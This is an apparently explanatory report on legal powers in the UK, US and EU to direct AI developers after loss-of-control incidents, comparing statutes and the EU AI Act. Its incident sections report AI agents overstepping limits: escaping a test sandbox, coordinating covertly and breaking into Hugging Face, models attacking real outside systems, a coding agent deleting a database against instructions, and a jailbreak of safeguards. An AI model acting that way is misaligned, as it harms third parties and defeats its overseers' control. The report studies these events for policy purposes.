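# Government powers to direct AI developers after a loss-of-control incident

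## What a power of direction is and what loss of control means

A power of direction is a statutory power to give a named person a binding instruction to do something or to stop doing it, backed by penalties. The instruction is called a direction, although some statutes and bills call it an order. In 2026 members of the UK Parliament proposed such a power for artificial intelligence. The worry is that an AI system may start acting outside its developer's control, and that a government may then want to make the developer restrict, suspend or shut it down rather than wait for the company to decide. The main companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

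### The power and its neighbours

A statute that creates a power of direction has to specify who may give a direction, to whom, the trigger (what facts must exist first, and how certain they must be), what the direction may require, and the consequences of disobeying it. For example, a safety inspector finds a saw without a guard in a workshop, judges that it could cut off someone's hand, and orders the owner to stop using it until he has fitted one. She doesn't need the owner's agreement or a judge's, and the owner faces prosecution if he keeps using the saw.

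Members of the House of Lords made the UK proposal in amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. According to Mondaq (2026), the amendments would let the Secretary of State, as a "last resort", direct the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system, or the closure of premises, in response to a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The government rejected the idea, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", since blocking access at home would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This objection concerns how much a direction could achieve and does not address whether a minister should be able to give one.

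A direction also differs from a ban. The private member's bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced in September 2026, also described by Mondaq, would prohibit artificial superintelligence outright. A prohibition binds everyone in advance, while a direction is based on the facts of one case and binds only its addressee, from the moment they receive it.

Other legal tools can also lead to a machine being switched off, and are easily confused with directions. A judge grants a court injunction at the request of someone with a legal claim, such as a householder who wants to stop a neighbour building across the boundary. A licence condition binds only those who need a licence, such as a pub that has to stop serving at midnight, so there is no condition to enforce where training a model requires no licence. A product recall covers goods that customers already have, as when a carmaker calls back cars with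 a faulty airbag. It fits badly with a model that has never left the developer's own computers, and with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, so that anyone may hold a copy and run it. Emergency regulations are temporary law for everyone in their reach; ministers might use them to close every road into a flooded town. They can do almost anything, but they generally require an emergency on a public scale, and a model misbehaving inside one company's research cluster may not look like an emergency until quite late.

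### Two meanings of loss of control

Loss of control has no settled definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, defines it as situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The words "adequately" and "potentially" leave much open to interpretation. The study found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that governments agree on a shared definition and criteria for detection.

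A few months later Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for such a definition in the literature and did not find one. The main disagreement is over whether the loss has to be hard to reverse. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, an expert review, instead required that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real case, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the code's wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but plainly not under the report's, because control was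 easy to regain.

Later documents have not closed the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) now defines loss of control to include cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so the term covers some cases where recovery is possible. The report concludes that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control under this definition. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the same definition in a plan to contain and neutralise such systems, and containment only makes sense if recovery is still possible in some cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older definition, in which there is no clear path to regaining control.

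Everyday use of the phrase "loss of control" has meanwhile become broader. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, and attributes the count to an observatory funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The count includes systems that lied or ignored instructions as well as systems that escaped their users' control. The entry is a machine-written summary in an incident monitor, so it is better evidence of how people use the phrase than of how often loss of control happens. A reader could conclude from the 2026 safety report that loss of control has never happened, and from this entry that it happens about ten times a day.

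Stix and colleagues' way out is to stop treating it as one thing. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. From these they drew three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
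- Strict loss of control: maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. These terms are useful, and the paper sensibly concludes that different degrees of loss of control suit different legal obligations. But the measurements behind the taxonomy are weak. It is supposed to rest on both severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both, so their chart cannot show an event that does little damage but is hard to stop, or one that is brief but very damaging. Their least damaging scenario costs $30 billion, so the literature they surveyed supplied no concrete example of a deviation,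 the category where everything that developers disclosed in 2026 seems to belong.

Economic damage also becomes clear only afterwards, but a government has to decide whether to give a direction before then. It therefore needs a definition based on what the developer can do. A direction works only if the developer can still obey it, so a power confined to cases where nobody can regain control of a system would become available at about the time it stopped being useful. Under the EU code's wording, however, a minister could intervene whenever a coding assistant disregarded its user. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, suggests a threshold between these two, where a model diverges from its authorised constraints to the extent that its human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. Adding an element of time makes this suitable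 for a power of direction. Loss of control then means that an AI system is acting outside its developer's instructions or authority in a way that the developer cannot promptly stop or correct.

Loss of control in this sense does not require the system to have goals or to end up in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that sufficient disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, without an AI gaining it. Leaving goals out of the definition matters for drafting, because evidence about a model's goals would be very hard to produce during an incident.

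### Misuse

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. In November 2026 a major cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays UK state benefits. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The department took services offline as a precaution, payments continued, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. On that account the attack was misuse, and the first priority is to stop the attacker. A direction to a developer might still help, for instance by requiring it to cut off an account, but the developer's system would not have stopped following its instructions.

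During an incident, it can be hard to tell whether a person is directing an AI agent or the agent is acting on its own. Burnham inferred the use of AI from the speed and nature of the activity, but an agent acting without human direction could leave similar traces. In July 2026, a company found an AI agent inside its systems, and for several days it was not clear whose agent it was.

### The attack on Hugging Face

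That company was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the tests and ran them in an environment that should have had no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

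The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

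Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and on 16 July it disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent in its infrastructure, as IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI of odd activity in its research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. The two companies compared stolen credentials on 20 July, found a match, and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion, and twelve from the escape, to learn that its own models were responsible.

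Even the twelve-day figure makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should. According to the company's report, agents had gained unintended internet access by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not know that agents had been passing messages to each other, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the report as an admission that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, which seems fair.

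The attack ended mostly without the developer's intervention. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its side. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity was already dropping by the morning of 12 July, because many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and because the break-in was yielding little the agents could use. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of internal research models involved and had locked down the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the attack. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI needed about ten days to complete the shutdown,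 even though it had full access to its own machines and every incentive to finish.

These dates come largely from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment, and reported that if OpenAI removed anything important to their conclusions, they said so. But they looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, and they did not check the company's report.

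OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". Under the narrow definition it was not a loss of control, since the company did get its systems back. It is harder to say whether OpenAI was "able to stop" them. It could presumably have ended the test runs on any day in July if it had understood what they were doing. It seems right to treat that lack of knowledge as inability, because a developer cannot promptly correct a problem it has not noticed. A definition that considered only whether an off switch existed would also exclude the largest incident of this kind that any developer disclosed that summer. Whether a particular bill's trigger would cover the incident depends on the bill's wording.

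### Anthropic's three breaches and the AISI test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, another frontier developer, to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations that day, when the first suspicious transcripts turned up. By the next day it had found three incidents, six runs in total, in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

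The earliest incidents had happened around three months before, in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had noticed, and nor had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach. No person stepped in during any of the attacks. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. It recognised in all four runs that the target was probably real, but never stopped for that reason. In another case, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published on a public registry ran on 15 real systems over about an hour, until the registry's security systems automatically removed it. In the remaining case, an internal research model ended its own attack after concluding that the target was real.

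These cases fit the term "loss of control" less well. Anthropic had asked the models to break into something and had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In July the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In a later, harsher assessment, it conceded that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment "of this severity". I doubt that the label matters much for a government deciding whether to intervene.

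The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with developers and is not a regulator, reported an incident of its own on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the tester in this case had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with its cyber safeguards off, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Here a government body was running the system, and in Anthropic's three cases the test environment belonged to Irregular, so a power that reached only developers might miss the people best placed to end a run.

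### The developers' own pauses

Both companies then stopped much more than the tests that had gone wrong. On 18 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had paused some AI training for that long. A significant number of workloads for Astra, OpenAI's next model, stayed on hold for longer, until the company could move them to environments that met a stricter security standard. It prioritised moving safety and alignment work.

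Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) links this pause both to the breaches Anthropic had found itself and to the AISI test. The public learned of the pause from a company blog post at the end of August.

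Each company decided for itself what to stop, for how long, and on what conditions to start again. There is no sign that any government directed these pauses.

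## What governments can already order under general laws

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own work in the summer of 2026, so nobody found out whether a government could have made them stop. But a few weeks earlier, the US government had used a law that Congress wrote to control exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. If laws like that one already let governments direct AI developers after an incident, a new power to do so is hard to justify.

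The July attack on Hugging Face is a useful test for each of these laws, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers and at least one of the models was unreleased. A law that covers only products on sale, foreign buyers, or disasters that have already spread would have been of little use.

### The Defense Production Act

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviews the federal statutes that might let a US administration track or license frontier models without new legislation from Congress. The memorandum, written for the Institute for Law & AI, was deliberately over-inclusive, yet it still concluded that existing law could not support a full licensing regime. Stopping one model is a smaller task than licensing all of them, so some of these statutes are worth re-examining for that purpose.

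The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the President direct private industry in the interests of national defence, a term Congress has widened to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, so anyone relying on it should first check what Congress has renewed.

Title I comes closest to a power to halt a company's work. The government can put a priority rating on a contract, which the company must then fill before its unrated orders. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities as it thinks necessary. Bullock and colleagues describe how the Commerce Department might stretch these powers into a restriction, by ordering companies that fail its requirements to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models, or by allocating scarce chips only to companies that comply. They call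 this unprecedentedly aggressive and think it unlikely. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic officials used priority ratings for their traditional purpose, in this case to speed up production of masks and ventilators. In an incident, the government could perhaps place a top-priority order for the computers running the model. This would be a roundabout way to order a shutdown, and the company could still run the model elsewhere.

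Title VII is more useful for gathering information. Section 705 lets the government demand information by regulation or subpoena. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI apparently relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing because safety testing is part of sophisticated manufacturing, but they conceded that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could still use section 705 to get the facts about an incident, but only if they knew which company to ask. Nobody investigating the Hugging Face attack knew this until 20 July 2026. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement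 that the President has approved. Several developers could use it to pause together, but it does not let the government compel a pause.

### Emergency powers over property and devices

Most US economic sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. He can then freeze property in which foreigners have an interest and forbid dealings in it. These powers would suit a stolen copy of a model running on servers abroad, or a foreign developer whose AI agents were attacking US companies. A US developer that has lost control of a model in its own data centre is a threat from inside the country, so the President's lawyers would have to find a foreign element to justify using the Act.

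According to Bullock and colleagues, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 authorises the seizure or shutdown of electronic "devices" in a national emergency, possibly including computers and servers. Of the laws they surveyed, it most directly describes what an official would want to do to a runaway model, but they rated it unlikely to be used. A government that invoked it would have to defend the claims that one company's incident is a national emergency and that a radio-era law covers a cluster of AI chips.

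### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive civilian technology. "Export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. Commerce usually works from a public list, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, about specific customers in China.

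Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a government order at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The order was an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In the passage that News Times (2026) reproduces, Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever located. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter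 threatened prosecution. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer in a suit against the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The order's text did not restrict American users, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government may have wanted this outcome. According to a reporter's post that Backlist copied, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the model could not be out, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." A copied post is weak evidence, but an immediate ban on every foreigner in the world could hardly have had another result.

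The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but others also opposed the order. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. On either account the concern was misuse, and neither side claimed that Anthropic had lost control of Fable 5.

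Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. The order was lifted 18 days after the models were withdrawn, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity.

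According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In his final letter, he reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

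### Whether the export order was lawful

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

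The Commerce Department stretched its export rules in two ways. First, it treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of cloud software and were still on its website. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to add this power, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it was missing. Second, Commerce relied on a concern about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that this concern had some factual basis, given the models' reported offensive capabilities, but it had never before been the basis for a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreigner, whatever their purpose.

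Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether the Act authorizes such an order, so a future administration could issue a similar one and a developer could challenge it in court.

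Two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress raised similar doubts in twelve questions they sent to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing the order.

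Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original safeguards as well as the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the evaluation behind the order either concerned something else or reached a different conclusion from the later tests.

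A congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal", and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The framework he pointed to, an executive order of 2 June, is voluntary. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) notes that the order set a 1 August deadline for a process to identify the models it covers, and that the deadline passed without a publicly confirmed result.

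Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies, a practice that also invites suspicion of political targeting. Anthropic, which would be subject to a power of direction, came close to arguing for one. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

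### How far export controls reach a model out of control

The June order shows that the US government can get a model withdrawn from the market within hours if the developer complies. But an export licence governs who may receive a technology, and nobody had received OpenAI's July agents as a product. If Commerce had sent OpenAI the same letter, the company's American staff could lawfully have continued the test runs, while its foreign staff would have lost access to the models they needed to investigate. Commerce could exempt them, but it took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's employees.

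The export regulations also mostly do not cover open-weight models. Bullock and colleagues explain that the regulations generally do not apply to software that its makers have published without restrictions on further distribution. A government would therefore have to issue an order before the developer publishes the model.

### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a much broader power to make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. The regulations can let a minister give orders, make it an offence to disobey them, and allow property to be requisitioned or destroyed. They could clearly require a developer to shut down a model.

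The Act's conditions restrict when the government can make emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be under way or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and the need must be urgent. They count as necessary only if relying on existing legislation would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or in one of its parts or regions, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare can mean death, injury, homelessness or damage to property. It can also mean disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, or to communications, transport or health services.

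A model acting without human direction does not count as war or terrorism, so ministers would have to treat the incident as a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment. An uncontrolled agent in the systems that run the electricity grid would qualify easily. The theft of code from Hugging Face almost certainly would not. The hardest case is a model that has begun to evade its monitors inside a laboratory but has harmed nobody. Ministers could act only if they were prepared to say that serious damage was about to follow, when even the developer might not know whether it was.

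The procedure is fast enough because a senior minister can make the regulations alone if waiting for the King to make them by Order in Council would cause serious delay. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, although the government can make new ones. They must also be proportionate, and the offences they create can carry no more than three months in prison.

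No government appears to have made regulations under Part 2. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public-health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead, so Part 2 is unlikely to be their first choice for an AI incident.

### UK controls on acquisitions and exports

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the government can review a deal in which someone gains control of a company or an asset, which can include software and source code. Buyers must notify the government of certain deals in advance in some sectors, including AI. The government can issue an interim order during the review, and afterwards a final order that requires people to do, or stop doing, whatever is necessary and proportionate. But these powers only cover risks that arise from the acquisition. If a foreign fund took a large stake in a British AI company, ministers could keep the fund away from the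 model weights, but they could not use the Act to respond if the company's model later escaped for reasons unrelated to the fund.

The Export Control Act 2002 would not let UK ministers copy the American order either. It lets them control exports of goods and transfers of technology, chiefly transfers abroad. Like American officials, British officials can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence if it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses in embargoed countries. However, the UK has no general rule that treats sharing technology with a foreign employee in London as an export, and the Act does not let ministers control how a developer runs its own model within the UK.

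### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The closest thing to a suitable general power in the UK is Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which would let the Secretary of State give directions on national-security grounds. The Bill was not yet law in late November 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

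The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as published by UK Parliament (2025), lets a minister issue directions in response to threats relating to network and information systems that pose a risk to national security. The threats may be actual or prospective, and a direction must be necessary and proportionate, according to UK Parliament's memorandum on the Bill. A direction can cover the management of systems, the supply of information, and the removal or modification of goods and services, according to the February 2026 committee debate in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026). It overrides conflicting statutory requirements, and the minister can withhold the reasons and skip consultation where national security calls for it. The minister can send the direction by email, according to TheyWorkForYou's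 *Clause 53*.

This would be quick and broad enough for many of the steps a minister might want in an incident, but it is less clear that it would cover an outright shutdown. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) records that the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick proposed in committee adding an express power to make organisations "remove, disable or modify" hardware and software, presumably because he did not think the original list was explicit enough.

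The larger problem is that directions can go only to regulators and the organisations they regulate for network security. These organisations already include operators of essential services such as energy, water and transport, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. The Bill adds larger managed IT providers, data centres, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. Training a frontier model does not bring a company within scope. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026), a UK data centre is covered if its capacity is at least one megawatt, or ten if it serves only its owner.

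A minister could therefore direct the data centre that houses a model, or a developer that owns a large enough data centre. A developer that also sells cloud computing could be covered because of that business, though whether a direction could extend to its research would be open to dispute. A company that trains its models on rented computers abroad and offers UK customers only a chatbot might not be covered at all, unless a regulator had already designated it as a critical supplier.

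The government was still rewriting this part of the Bill in the Lords. Amendments in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would describe the power as one for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests" and drop the references to regulated persons and network and information systems. These amendments change the Bill's overview clause, so they do not themselves widen the power, but they may reflect wider changes elsewhere. Anyone drafting a power over AI developers should work from the final text.

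### The laws compared

The last column of the table shows how each law would apply to OpenAI's July incident. For the UK laws, we assume the developer is in the UK.

| Law | Who can be directed | Trigger | Speed | Gap left for a loss-of-control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US) | Private companies in the US | Needs of national defence, broadly defined | Quick for a priority contract; no precedent for a stop order | Helps to obtain information or steer production; no clear power to stop a model |
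| IEEPA (US) | People and companies under US jurisdiction, over property with a foreign interest | Declared emergency over a threat substantially from abroad | Immediate once the President has declared the emergency | The threat comes from inside the US |
| Communications Act 1934, s. 606(c) (US) | Holders of electronic devices, possibly including servers | National emergency | Immediate on paper | Doubtful whether it covers AI computing clusters |
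| Export Control Reform Act 2018 (US) | A single named company, by private letter | Emerging technology essential to national security, or risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Hours in June 2026 | Limits who gets access, not what the developer runs; no court has ruled on its use for AI access |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | Anyone in the UK | Serious damage to welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism, under way or about to occur | Hours; lapses after 30 days, or sooner without Parliament's approval | An incident inside one company may not count as an emergency until late |
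| National Security and Investment Act 2021 (UK) | Parties to an acquisition and others connected with it | National-security risk arising from the acquisition | Interim order available once the government calls the deal in | No power without an acquisition that causes the risk |
| Export Control Act 2002 (UK) | Exporters and those who transfer technology | Listed technology, or certain weapons and military uses | Quick for a notice to one exporter; slower for a new listing | Does not govern how a developer runs a model at home |
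| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Part 4 (UK) | Regulated organisations and their regulators | National-security risk from a threat to network and information systems, in the Bill as introduced | Potentially hours; delivery by email | Not law in late November 2026; does not cover frontier developers as such |

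## What AI laws already let regulators order

A few countries have passed AI laws, and some of these let an official restrict or stop a model without relying on export control or emergency powers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, whether as a power for an official, a duty on a company or a feature that designers must build in. Most of the seven target a service or its use, such as a chatbot that breaks content rules. Of these, only the EU AI Act lets a regulator act on the underlying general-purpose model, so it comes closest to a power to direct frontier developers.

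### The EU AI Act step by step

The Act puts duties on every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The duties are heavier if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control among the large-scale risks that developers of these models must address. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply.

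As a first step, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act sets no number of days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the code's deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and in July OpenAI took twelve days after its agents escaped to learn that they had attacked Hugging Face.

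Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" at any time if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert does not bind the developer, but it gives the Commission grounds to investigate without waiting for a report.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Because the Commission chooses the deadline, this step could take days or weeks.

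If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also evaluate a model without asking questions first if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Act sets no time limit for this step, which is probably the slowest. By May 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without securing access, although the UK's AISI had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand access, but in September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An evaluation started from scratch would probably take at least weeks.

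Article 93 contains the power to give orders. On the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the trigger for the whole article is "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may then request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- measures to mitigate a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
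- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Act calls these "requests", but they are in effect directions, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses one. Perez puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any commitments the developer offers binding, but it can skip this stage. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, except in urgent cases. This requirement comes from a general EU rule on product safety that the Act borrows.

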